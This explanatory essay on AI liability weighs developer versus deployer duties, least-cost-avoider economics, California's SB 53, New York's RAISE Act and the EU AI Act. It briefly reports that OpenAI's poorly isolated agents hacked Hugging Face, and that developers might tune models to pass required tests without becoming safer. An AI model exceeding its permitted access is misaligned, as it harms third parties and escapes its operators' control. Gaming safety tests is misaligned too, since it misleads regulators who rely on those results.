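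He also predicted that regulators and private claimants would pursue the AI company whenever they could, because it was better known and seemed able to pay. The party directly responsible would then have less reason to be careful. He accepted that naming one clearly liable party could lower the cost of running the legal system, but thought the weaker incentives would outweigh the savings.

The argument is convincing for a regulated firm that knows what it is doing with the model, but weaker for an individual who does not realise that a transaction raises a legal question and so never seeks advice. Solowey gave no cost figures for either case. The bill also stopped short of the full liability that he warned could bankrupt AI providers, since it would have spared those that took reasonable precautions.

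In a March 2023 white paper, the British government chose to rely on existing regulators rather than propose a general AI law or a new AI regulator. It asked them to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and accountability, in their own fields. It argued that a chatbot sorting customer requests for an online clothing shop should not face the same rules as a similar one used in medical diagnosis.

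The government soon doubted that this would be enough for the most capable models, and in February 2024 it set out early ideas for binding requirements on their developers. The new government elected that July said in the King's Speech that it would seek to legislate for those developers, but it had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025.

AI in medicine is still regulated by sector. The medicines regulator and NHS England set the duties around AI scribes, drawing on long experience with devices and patient records. But these duties also depend on categories that predate the technology, so the makers of some scribes do not have to report serious incidents. Curl and Rozenshtein warn of such gaps. They also warn that two agencies may impose conflicting rules on a health chatbot that also answers insurance questions, and that a regulator can grow too close to the industry it supervises.

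### Risks that arise in the finished system

Britain first focused on how AI is used and later considered rules for models. The EU added extensive duties for the developers of powerful models, and Carey (2025) argues in *Regulating Uncertainty* that this left a "blind spot" around the products built on those models.

Under the final AI Act, developers of the most capable models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks to, for example, public health, security or fundamental rights. A firm that builds a product on one of these models has no such duty. Unless the product is for a high-risk use, the firm mainly has to meet transparency requirements, such as marking output as artificial.

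Carey objects that a model creates the potential for harm but cannot affect people until somebody makes it part of a system. A company could therefore put a powerful model into a product that the law classes as minimal risk and avoid closer scrutiny of how the product behaves.

Training compute is a poor guide to how dangerous a model will be in use. Carey points out that a model below the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk if somebody integrated it into critical infrastructure, while a larger model might pose none. The Act partly covers that example, because it already treats some safety components of critical infrastructure as high-risk. It leaves a wider gap for a popular chatbot that summarises the news, which could distort public debate without falling under any listed high-risk use.

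This argument supports adding duties on systems but gives little reason to remove those on models. Carey assumes that any system built on a systemically risky model inherits the risk, which is also a reason to reduce the risk in the model first. He recognises that extra duties downstream could overburden small firms, and that many separate companies might manage the same risk inconsistently.

### Who answers for an AI agent

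At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, discussed who is responsible when an AI agent acts by itself. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan) quotes him as saying that "if someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it", nobody would ask what to do about the tool. He regarded human-like descriptions of agents as an attempt to shield companies from liability. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) reports that, according to Ferguson, companies had described systems acting beyond human control, but later reviews of the audit trails showed that the systems were carrying out instructions.

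Ferguson's principle assigns responsibility to whoever gives an agent its instructions. That is usually the deployer, but it can be any company in the chain. He was speaking after a summer in which OpenAI's own agents, which the company had not properly isolated, had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In that case the developer was also operating the agents. Days after the speech, the FTC was conducting an industry-wide investigation of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers, according to BNN Bloomberg's *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026).

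This argument also applies best when the tool does what somebody told it to do. The hospital told its AI scribe to write an accurate note, but the scribe left out an allergy. Nothing was wrong with the instruction, so it does not help determine who should have prevented the error.

Ferguson had taken a clearer position on suppliers and users in 2024, when, as a commissioner, he dissented from an FTC order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool that could generate fake consumer reviews. He argued that punishing a developer because others could use a multipurpose tool to deceive stretched the agency's authority and threatened innovation. Bloomberg Law's *FTC to Avoid AI Regs Focus on Kids Privacy Sparing Rulemaking* (2026) reports that the FTC, under his leadership, set the order aside in December 2025.

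A fake review, like a phishing email, may look ordinary, and only the user knows whether anyone bought the product. But a company hosting the model would have good reason to suspect misuse if it saw one account produce thousands of reviews, which is why Narayanan and Kapoor want hosts to monitor for it.

### Obvious harms and unwilling users

Supporters of this view generally accept an exception for harms that do not depend on context. Narayanan and Kapoor want developers to make models refuse requests for child sexual abuse material. Curl and Rozenshtein suggest that for such material, the law might make every party in the production chain liable for the full damage. They also consider context-independent harms rare, because so many capabilities have both good and bad uses. But rare harms can still matter more than common ones, since one successful attack with a biological weapon could outweigh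 a great many misleading advertisements.

Narayanan and Kapoor's correction to their essay suggests a better test than context alone. They had originally listed sexual images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that a model cannot determine whether the subject has consented. They still thought it worthwhile for developers to block all nude images, because losing the legitimate ones does much less harm than losing the ability to write emails. A developer may therefore be the right party to act even when it cannot tell good requests from bad, provided that refusing both does little damage. The same reasoning could justify refusing some detailed questions about dangerous viruses, although the harm to researchers would be greater.

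Malicious users are a harder problem, because a criminal who runs a phishing campaign is also the party putting the model to use, and would ignore a duty to assess risks or report incidents. Penalties can deter some offenders, but Curl and Rozenshtein note that punishing someone requires a defendant whom the authorities can identify and reach. Offenders can use anonymous accounts and foreign servers, and punishment comes only after the harm.

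Other companies can sometimes prevent the harm. An email provider can block a malicious message, and an online marketplace could check the identity of people buying hazardous chemicals. These defences work whichever model a criminal used, and even if the criminal used none. But large platforms handle billions of transactions, so even a low error rate affects millions of legitimate ones. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that downstream defences impose "a great cost on the rest of society", and think developers should, morally, bear some of it.

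Careless deployers are easier to hold to account, since a hospital or bank has an address, a licence and a regulator. But a rule can require a person to check the output without ensuring that they check it carefully. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the criticism that human overseers may simply "rubber-stamp" AI decisions, and the GPs who corrected a tenth or less of what their scribes produced may be an example. Deployers may also lack the technical knowledge to find faults, and some research suggests that duties on users alone can reduce safety. A regulator can respond to careless checking by inspecting how a hospital checks its notes and how much time it gives doctors to do so, both of which the hospital controls.

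When a person uses a developer's own chatbot at home, regulators have no intermediary, such as a hospital or bank, to inspect. The developer trained the model, designed the product and runs the service, and it is the only business that can see the conversation. A law aimed at those who put models to use would therefore have to cover the developer too, at least as the operator of the chatbot.

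## The case for placing duties on the few developers of foundation models

A fault in a foundation model can appear in every product that runs on it. Supporters of duties on developers argue that correcting the fault once, in the model, costs far less than having every software firm and hospital guard against it separately. In legal terms, they regard the developer as the least-cost avoider. This is probably true for some harms but not others, and the theory behind the term offers a fairly good way to tell which.

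### The origins of the least-cost avoider

The idea goes back to the economist Ronald Coase, who objected in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) to the habit of assuming that if A harms B, the law must restrain A. Restraining A also harms A, so the law has to choose which harm to allow.

One of Coase's examples is a cattle-raiser whose animals stray onto a neighbour's crops. A fence costs $9 a year. Three steers destroy crops worth $6 and four destroy crops worth $10, so the fence is worth its price only if there are at least four steers. Coase showed that if the neighbours can bargain at no cost, the cattle-raiser will keep the same number of steers whoever has to pay for the damage. If he is liable, he counts the damage among his costs. If he is not, the farmer will offer him money to keep fewer animals, so keeping them means giving up that money.

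Coase called costless bargaining "a very unrealistic assumption". People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side keeps to it. When this costs more than the bargain is worth, the parties are stuck with whatever the law first decided.

Guido Calabresi, a law professor at Yale, worked out whom the law should choose in such cases. His 1970 book, *The Costs of Accidents*, called this party the "cheapest cost avoider" and defined it through a thought experiment in which the cost of accidents first falls on a random person, who can pay others to behave differently. The cheapest cost avoider is the party it would be most worthwhile to pay.

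Two years later, *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts* (Calabresi and Hirschoff, 1972) turned this into a test for courts. Under the Learned Hand test, a common test for negligence, a court multiplies the probability of an accident by the harm it would do and compares the result with the cost of preventing it. Calabresi and Hirschoff would instead have the court decide only which party was in the best position to do this cost-benefit analysis and act on it. That party would pay for the accidents whether or not it had been careless, and could decide for itself which precautions were worth the cost.

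This approach is attractive for AI because a court or regulator is unlikely to know what it would cost to stop a language model from inventing details, and would only need to know who could find out. But the party best able to weigh the costs may not be the one best able to act, as Calabresi and Hirschoff acknowledged in a footnote, and a court then has to compare the parties' advantages. In the hospital case, the developer can retrain the model, while the hospital can more easily learn how often an invented phrase reaches a prescription and how badly patients suffer.

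### One fix or a thousand

An example with invented figures shows why the developer may still be the better choice. Suppose 1,000 deployers use products based on one model, and each expects to lose 5,000 a year through a particular fault, or 5 million in total. The developer can fix the fault once for 2 million, or each deployer can install its own fix for 3,000, which comes to 3 million. Either method removes 80% of the loss, saving 4 million. The net gain is therefore 2 million if the developer fixes the fault and 1 million if the deployers do.

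The upstream fix costs the same however many deployers there are, but the total cost of the downstream fixes rises with each deployer. The two cost the same at about 667 deployers (2 million divided by 3,000), and with fewer deployers the downstream fixes are cheaper. Below 500 deployers, the upstream fix costs more than it saves.

The answer also changes if the harm depends on context. The developer might then be able to remove only 20% of the loss, because it cannot tell a correct "no known drug allergies" from a dangerous one. It would spend 2 million to save 1 million. With 1,000 deployers, the developer's fix has to remove at least 60% of the loss to match the deployers' fixes.

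| Invented case | Net gain, upstream fix | Net gain, downstream fixes |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deployers, either method removes 80% | 2 million | 1 million |
| 667 deployers, either method removes 80% | about 0.67 million | about 0.67 million |
| 400 deployers, either method removes 80% | −0.4 million | 0.4 million |
| 1,000 deployers, upstream fix removes only 20% | −1 million | 1 million |

If bargaining had no costs, as in Coase's hypothetical world, the deployers in the first case would obtain the upstream fix without any law. Each could pay the developer 2,000 and come out 2,000 ahead, compared with 1,000 from making its own fix. But a thousand organisations would have to find each other and agree, and each would gain more if the other 999 paid. The developer could instead charge everyone more for a safer model, provided that customers could tell it was safer. Stanford's CRFM argued in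 2023 that customers lack the information to tell. If so, the market will not reliably produce the cheaper fix, but a legal duty can.

Requiring both fixes would waste money in the first case. Once the developer has acted, each deployer has an expected loss of only 1,000 left, and would spend 3,000 to reduce it by 800. But real deployers differ. A large hospital that began with an expected loss of 50,000 would still face 10,000 after the upstream fix, and could spend 3,000 to save another 8,000. So even a very good upstream fix may leave a case for extra duties on the deployers with the most at stake.

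### Which faults a developer can fix

The calculation assumes that developers can fix a fault effectively in the model itself, which seems plausible for some faults. Curl and Rozenshtein give the example of a model that people can trick into revealing its training data, a weakness that applications built on the model can inherit. Language bias may be another example. *A law for foundation models* points out that over 60% of websites are in English, and that OpenAI knew its training data for GPT-4 had language biases as a result. A firm building a recruitment tool on GPT-4 could not inspect or change that data, but the Commission's original proposal for the AI Act would have held the firm accountable for the consequences, with penalties of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover.

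The recruitment firm could also address such faults by fine-tuning the model on better examples, filtering the results or buying a different model, so supporters go a little too far when they sometimes claim that only the developer can repair them. But these measures may work less well than a repair by the developer, and every firm with the same problem has to pay for them separately. Hacker called the developer the least-cost avoider in 2023 mainly because of this repetition.

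Developers also tend to have the money and staff for safety work, unlike a two-person firm with a scheduling app. Williams and colleagues consider developers a sensible place to start because they are generally well-resourced and can take effective measures, and note that several, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, had already adopted frameworks for managing the risks of their models. But even developers' experts may not know what to do. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that nobody has a good definition of "safe enough", that any set of tests may miss new kinds of failure, and that developers might tune their models to pass the required tests without making them safer.

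*Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (Wentworth, 2023) argues that the law should usually hold manufacturers liable for users' careless mistakes, because any product with enough users will have some who are tired or distracted. Its opening example is an aeroplane in which the levers for the flaps and the landing gear were identical and side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear by mistake as they came in to land, until somebody attached a small rubber wheel to one of the levers. One reader of the essay explained the economics by noting that the maker changes the design once, which spares all the users from having to take constant care.

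Doctors who sign draft notes without reading them closely fit this description. But the equivalent of the rubber wheel would probably be a warning next to the allergy line, or a screen that shows the transcript beside the note, and the software firm designs those. Wentworth's argument supports placing duties on whoever designs the thing that people misuse, and in an AI supply chain that is often not the company that trained the model.

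Wentworth would also make manufacturers liable for deliberate misuse, but the same reader disagreed. Refraining from malice takes a user almost no effort, whereas the maker has to design in advance against an intelligent opponent who can study the defences and adapt. Curl and Rozenshtein likewise suggest that the user may be the least-cost avoider of intentional misuse. This is hard to dispute on cost alone, but when the authorities cannot find the user, they may have to turn to the least-cost avoider among the parties they can reach.

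### How many companies a regulator would have to watch

Curl and Rozenshtein mention "roughly twelve frontier labs" (developers of the most advanced models), including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, in a footnote on the companies that buy expert training data. There is no comparable count of downstream companies, but there are many more of them. Stanciuc found 27 AI scribes in use in English healthcare alone. OpenAI said in November 2025 that it had more than one million paying business customers, although many of them only use ChatGPT at work and build nothing. Williams and colleagues expect the number of downstream developers to keep growing.

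The difference in numbers matters for enforcement because, as Curl and Rozenshtein report from research on crime, the certainty of punishment deters people far more than its severity. An authority that could carry out 24 thorough inspections a year could visit each of twelve developers twice. If it had to cover 1,000 deployers instead, each could expect a visit about once every 42 years, and fines would have to be heavy to make up for the tiny chance of receiving one. Enforcement also has more force against well-known companies because they have reputations to protect.

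A regulator can easily check whether a developer submitted a model for review before release. Even at a single company, it is much harder to check whether staff follow the published safety policy, and the regulator may have to rely on whistleblowers and audits.

The figure of twelve also covers only frontier developers. Many other organisations train smaller models or release modified versions of existing ones, and a duty on every developer of a foundation model would apply to them too. Curl and Rozenshtein warn that where new companies can enter a market easily, rules that bind only established companies may push customers towards less scrupulous suppliers. Training a frontier model from scratch is too expensive for most newcomers, but they can start from an open-weight model that somebody else has trained.

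The small number of developers matters less in fields such as medicine, where someone already supervises the deployers. The case for placing duties on developers is stronger for general chatbots and office software, whose users have no such supervisor.

### When both parties have to act

Looking for a least-cost avoider makes sense only if one party's precautions can replace the other's. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa, 2007) explains this condition with a standard model from the economics of accidents. Two parties spend *x* and *y* on care, and the expected loss from accidents, *l*(*x*, *y*), falls as they spend more. The social goal is to minimize *l*(*x*, *y*) + *x* + *y*.

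Under *alternative care*, more care by one party makes care by the other less productive (the cross-derivative *l*<sub>xy</sub> is positive). If a manufacturer makes a dangerous tool safer, for example, its customers gain less from handling it cautiously. Least-cost avoidance is the extreme case, in which the second party should spend nothing on care once the first has acted. Under *joint care*, each party's precautions make the other's more productive (the cross-derivative is negative), so a duty on one party alone may achieve very little.

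An AI scribe could easily require care from both the developer and the software firm that deploys it. Suppose the developer trains its model to mark statements it is unsure about, and the firm displays the marks so that doctors know what to check. Each precaution does little without the other, because doctors need both the marks and a display that shows them. In an invented example, 1,000 deployers each expect to lose 8,000, and the precautions cost the same as before, 2 million for the developer and 3 million for the deployers together. Either precaution alone removes 10% of the loss, but both together remove 80%. A duty on the developer alone would cost 2 million and save 0.8 million, and a duty on the deployers alone would cost 3 million for the same saving. Duties on both would cost 5 million and save 6.4 million, a net gain of 1.4 million.

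Such figures are rarely available in real cases, and people may disagree even about what type of care was needed. Curl and Rozenshtein describe an AI system that produces plausible medical misinformation, which a user relies on. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious about medical claims, the deployer could have added warnings, the platform that spread the text could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. Curl and Rozenshtein expect reasonable people to disagree about which of these would have been cheapest or most effective. For invented answers in general, they suggest that developers and deployers may both be well placed to invest in prevention, so the principle narrows the choice of responsible party but doesn't settle it.

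Health law specialists Price and Cohen (2023) reach a similar view of medical AI in *Locating Liability for Medical AI*. They conclude that neither the developer nor the hospital is "precisely in position to be the cheapest cost avoider" when a system injures a patient. One reason is what they call contextual bias, which means that a system's performance may vary substantially from one place to another. A developer might test its product carefully at one hospital and still not know how it will perform at the next.

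Price and Cohen would make hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, but only if the hospitals have the information they need to adapt and monitor the AI. If a developer keeps that information secret, they would shift liability to the developer. This gives the developer a strong reason to disclose it, even though the hospital is mainly liable. The scheme would be harder to apply to the scribe because three companies are involved. A court would have to find out whether the software firm withheld the information or never received it from the company that trained the model.

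Liability also requires somebody to reconstruct what happened. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, an economic analysis, finds that strong liability for an AI's errors works well if the records can distinguish those errors from the natural course of a disease and from a patient's failure to follow advice. With poor records, the payments that penalize the AI's errors also insure patients against the results of their own unseen behaviour. The developer may design these records, and so influence its own future liability. In the missed-allergy case, a saved transcript would show which component had failed.

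A safety obligation avoids part of this difficulty because a regulator can enforce it before anyone gets hurt. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa show that this can help even under alternative care, where only one party needs to take precautions. If neither party knows the other's costs, neither can predict which of them a court will later identify as the least-cost avoider, and both may do too little. If a regulator fines parties for omitting a precaution, whether or not an accident follows, each party knows in advance what it must do. Their model assumes an ideal regulator. It also assumes that the parties cannot make agreements beforehand, so it fits a hospital and a distant model developer better than a developer and the software firm that buys from it.

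### SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act

American states have gone furthest in writing laws for a small group of developers. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to be able to shut these models down, and to withhold any that posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used in high-risk settings.

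Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as the stricter of the two. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls it the first enforceable framework in the United States for the most advanced AI systems.

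California's SB 53 (full text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025) defines two groups of developers. A "frontier developer" is anyone who trains a foundation model with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

All frontier developers must publish basic information about each new frontier model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions. They must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Large frontier developers have to do more:

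- They must publish and follow a framework for catastrophic risks, which explains among other things how they test for dangerous capabilities, what they do about them and how they use outside assessors.
- With each new frontier model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results.
- They must regularly send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, by default every three months.

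SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The missed allergy is far outside this definition. California has therefore placed duties on developers mainly for harms they can recognise without knowing much about a customer's business, and the case for choosing developers is strongest for those harms.

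SB 53 lets developers decide which precautions are adequate, much as Calabresi and Hirschoff wanted to let the best-placed party weigh the costs. But under their test, that party also paid for the accidents, so it had a reason to weigh the costs properly. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue, and the law creates no new duty to compensate victims. Publicity may add some pressure, but the law gives a developer less reason to choose an expensive precaution than Calabresi and Hirschoff's test would.

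New York's RAISE Act follows the same pattern. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, and a computing cost of more than $100 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it closer to SB 53, including the $500 million revenue threshold. The Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

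Thresholds like these become outdated quickly. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions. It must consider whether companies can tell in advance whether the law will cover them, and whether outsiders can verify this. The legislature also acknowledged in SB 53 that smaller companies' models may come to pose catastrophic risks, which might require further laws.

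Congress may override the states before then. A bipartisan House draft from June 2026, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. It would also bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That wording seems to cover SB 53 and the RAISE Act, but probably not a law on one use of AI, such as the Illinois ban on AI therapy. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group complained the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

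Senate negotiators went further in a draft that emerged in September. It would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026) notes that members of Congress have introduced dozens of AI bills. The state laws remain in force unless Congress overrides them. Both drafts would keep the main duties on developers, so the dispute over pre-emption is mostly about who should regulate these companies and how strictly.

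### Whether upstream duties protect the largest developers

Opponents of upstream duties often say that the duties entrench the companies they are supposed to restrain. *A law for foundation models* raised this concern about the uniform duties in the European Parliament's Article 28b, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could afford to comply quickly and already had a considerable lead. The Future Society's cost estimates partly support the concern, since compliance was a heavier burden for the smaller of its two example models.

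The essay's remedy was to limit the duties to a list of "systemic" models. The EU already has special rules for online platforms with more than 45 million monthly users, and the Commission could likewise add leading models to the list and remove them once they fell behind. The thresholds in California and New York work similarly. Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a small model has no duties, and one that trains a frontier model but has little revenue has only the lighter ones. Such rules burden the leaders more than the companies trying to catch up, but they don't cover models below the compute threshold, which may still be dangerous.

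Exempting developers from duties can also entrench them. *A law for foundation models* criticised the Commission's 2021 draft for favouring a few dominant upstream companies, whose customers would have been responsible for faults they could not inspect. Small firms asked for upstream duties in 2023 partly for this reason. The entrenchment objection therefore holds against uniform duties on all developers, but it is not a general reason to move the duties downstream.

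Even with thresholds, regulation might still give large developers some advantages. Williams and colleagues expect that rules on upstream developers will have to cover the risks from downstream modifications, for example by limiting which changes customers can make. They warn that developers might become too restrictive in response. A developer that sells its own applications could use safety as an excuse to refuse access to a competitor.

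Relying on a few companies also has political and technical drawbacks. Curl and Rozenshtein cite the legal scholar Tim Wu, who argues that highly concentrated industries gain outsized lobbying power and capture their regulators. A dozen rich companies are easy to supervise, but they can also organise easily, and the regulator may depend on them for technical knowledge. If one dominant developer makes a mistake, the damage may be worse than if one of many competitors does, and there are fewer rivals to notice it. Fixing a thousand products at once saves work, but a faulty fix puts the same fault in all of them.

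## The case for dividing duties by what each party controls and knows

Because the developer controls the model and the hospital knows its patients, many lawyers and standard-setters want to assign each safety task to whoever can do it. The EU AI Act is the fullest attempt to put this division into law, and Colorado has passed a narrower version. Both laws rely on companies to share information with each other that they might prefer to keep private.

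### A rule for allocating tasks

The most precise version of this idea is in the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, voluntary guidance that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, updated in January 2025. The profile recommends that an organisation take on a risk-management task if its information, capability or opportunity to develop capability is either "sufficient for constructive action" or "substantially greater than others in the value chain".

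Because either condition is enough, several parties can be responsible for the same task. If the developer, the software firm and the hospital can all usefully check whether a scribe leaves out allergies, all three should, and none can use the others' tests as an excuse not to. The condition about having substantially more capability than others matters for tasks that nobody does well. Perhaps no company can reliably predict how a new model will handle very long consultations, but if the developer is much closer to doing so than anyone else, it should try. Parties also cannot avoid a duty by staying ignorant, because the conditions include capability they could develop. A hospital that has never audited its notes cannot plead a lack of data, since it could start auditing them.

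The Berkeley rule often assigns responsibility to two or three parties, whereas the search for a least-cost avoider is meant to identify only one. Including several parties is safer when nobody knows whose precautions work best, but companies will sometimes pay for the same precaution twice. The rule is also vague where a dispute is most likely, because it sets no numerical threshold for "substantially greater". Since the guidance is voluntary, each organisation decides for itself whether the phrase applies to it.

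Under the profile, for example, developers should do the testing that requires direct access to the model or its training data, look for dangerous capabilities and foreseeable misuse, and share what they know about limitations and incidents, including near misses. Downstream developers and deployers should manage the risks of their own setting, ask for more information when they need it, and report serious faults to the developer if they could harm other customers. In the case of the missed allergy, such a report could let the developer warn every other firm that had built a scribe on the same model.

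Hacker, Engel and Mauer had proposed a similar division in *Regulating ChatGPT and Other Large Generative AI Models* (2023), while the EU was still negotiating the AI Act. Their scheme has three layers:

- Minimum standards would apply to all large generative models.
- The heavier duties would apply only to high-risk uses, and mainly to the companies that choose those uses.
- Companies along the chain would have to collaborate, so that a firm with a high-risk product could obtain what it needed from the model's developer.

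They thought it unworkable to make a developer manage the risks of every possible use of its model. To protect trade secrets, they drew on American pre-trial discovery, in which a court can order a company to hand over documents and limit who may read them. Hacker later argued for safety testing of all foundation models, which would add considerably to the duties in the first layer.

Reed and colleagues, whose research Microsoft helped to fund, would keep the bank or hospital primarily responsible. Regulators would also hold companies further up the supply chain to account, according to what each contributed to the risk, knew about it and could have done to prevent it.

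### What the AI Act requires of model developers

In EU law, the "provider" of an AI model or system is the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Under Article 53 of the AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation for the authorities, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the model's training content. It must also give companies that want to build the model into their own systems enough documentation to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own legal duties.

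An annex lists the minimum contents of that documentation, including the tasks the model is for, its acceptable uses, its number of parameters, the longest input it accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. The list does not mention error rates, so the maker of an AI scribe might have to argue that it cannot understand the model's limitations without knowing how often the model invents details in a long summary. Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence owe neither set of documentation, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

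Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The provider must evaluate the model, secure it and its hardware, report serious incidents, and assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from the model's development, release or use. Because this last duty covers use, the developer is responsible for some of what its customers do, but only where the possible harm is very large.

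*Regulating AI Agents* notes that the Act gives little attention to malicious misuse, while the code of practice for model providers requires extensive measures against it.

### What the Act requires of system providers and deployers

The provider of a high-risk system has the longest list of duties. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, use suitable data, build in automatic logging, write instructions, make human oversight possible and reach an appropriate level of accuracy. Before selling the system, it must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the law's requirements. Afterwards, it must monitor the system and report serious incidents.

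Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign oversight to competent people, keep the logs it controls for at least six months and report problems to the provider. The deployer is responsible for the quality of its input data only to the extent that it controls that data. Public bodies and some private deployers, such as banks that score borrowers, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

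If the hospital were in the EU, these duties might not help the patient with the penicillin allergy. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, or if it has one of a few listed uses, such as emergency triage. A scribe that only drafts notes may meet neither condition. The developer of its language model would still owe documentation under Article 53. The software firm has the most control over the finished product but would have few duties under the Act, which is an example of the blind spot that Carey criticised. The hospital would have to support its staff's understanding of AI, but under a 2026 amendment it would not have to guarantee any specific level of understanding.

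Article 25 deals with parties that change roles. A deployer, distributor or other company becomes the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations:

- It puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank job applicants could fall into the last group. It would then have the full duties of a provider, on the reasonable theory that its decision created the risk, but it may not know that it has become a provider.

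### How much modification makes a new provider

Article 25 covers systems and does not settle when a firm that fine-tunes a model becomes the provider of a new one. The European Commission said in guidelines of July 2025 that a firm should generally count as the provider of the modified model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

An example with invented figures shows how high this threshold is. By a common approximation, training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or part of a word) of text, so a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens of training text took about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The threshold is a third of that, or 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning the model on 100 million tokens of clinical notes would take the scribe's maker about 4.2 × 10^19 FLOP. To reach the threshold, it would need 50,000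 times as many tokens, or 5 trillion.

If a firm cannot find out or estimate how much computing power was used to train the original model, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP otherwise. The Commission generally treats models above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose. In the example, the threshold would be about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, still some 800 times what the firm used.

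The Commission accepted that few modifications would reach the threshold at first. A firm whose modification does reach it has to document only its own changes, which fits the control principle because the firm cannot describe training that another company carried out. Below the threshold, the division of duties fits the principle less well. If fine-tuning makes a model more likely to write stock phrases about allergies, the original developer may never hear of it, and the firm that caused the problem has no duties as a model provider. Computing power is also a poor measure of a modification's effect, because a short fine-tuning run can remove a model's refusals.

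### The 2026 amendment

Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July. Duties for the listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, now start on 2 December 2027. Those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028. A system already on the market when its duties start is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

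The rules for models kept their original start dates. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, which reproduces the consolidated timetable, shows that they have applied since 2 August 2025, except for the article on fines. That article and the Commission's powers to investigate model providers took effect on 2 August 2026. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can now enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

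| Party | Main duties under the AI Act | Start date | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | Documentation, copyright policy, summary of training content | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
| Provider of a model with systemic risk | The same, plus evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and security | 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | AI Office |
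| Provider of a high-risk system | Risk management, logs, instructions, assessment before sale, monitoring | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | Correct use, human oversight, monitoring, reporting | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Mostly national authorities |

The Commission first drafted the Act to regulate uses of AI, but the EU can enforce the Act's rules on models at least 16 months before its main rules on uses. The exception is the short list of banned practices, which has applied since February 2025.

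The European Union attributed the delay to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up their authorities in time. These causes give some practical support to the argument for regulating a small number of companies, because rules for high-risk uses need standards for many kinds of product and working authorities in 27 countries, while the rules for models needed one office and a code of practice.

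### One ban, different duties

The amendment also banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. This ban has applied since 2 December 2026, and it divides responsibility more finely than the rest of the Act.

A provider breaks the ban if it sells a system to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer breaks it only by using a system to make such images. A design studio that creates lawful pictures with a badly protected image generator doesn't break the ban, even though the generator's provider might.

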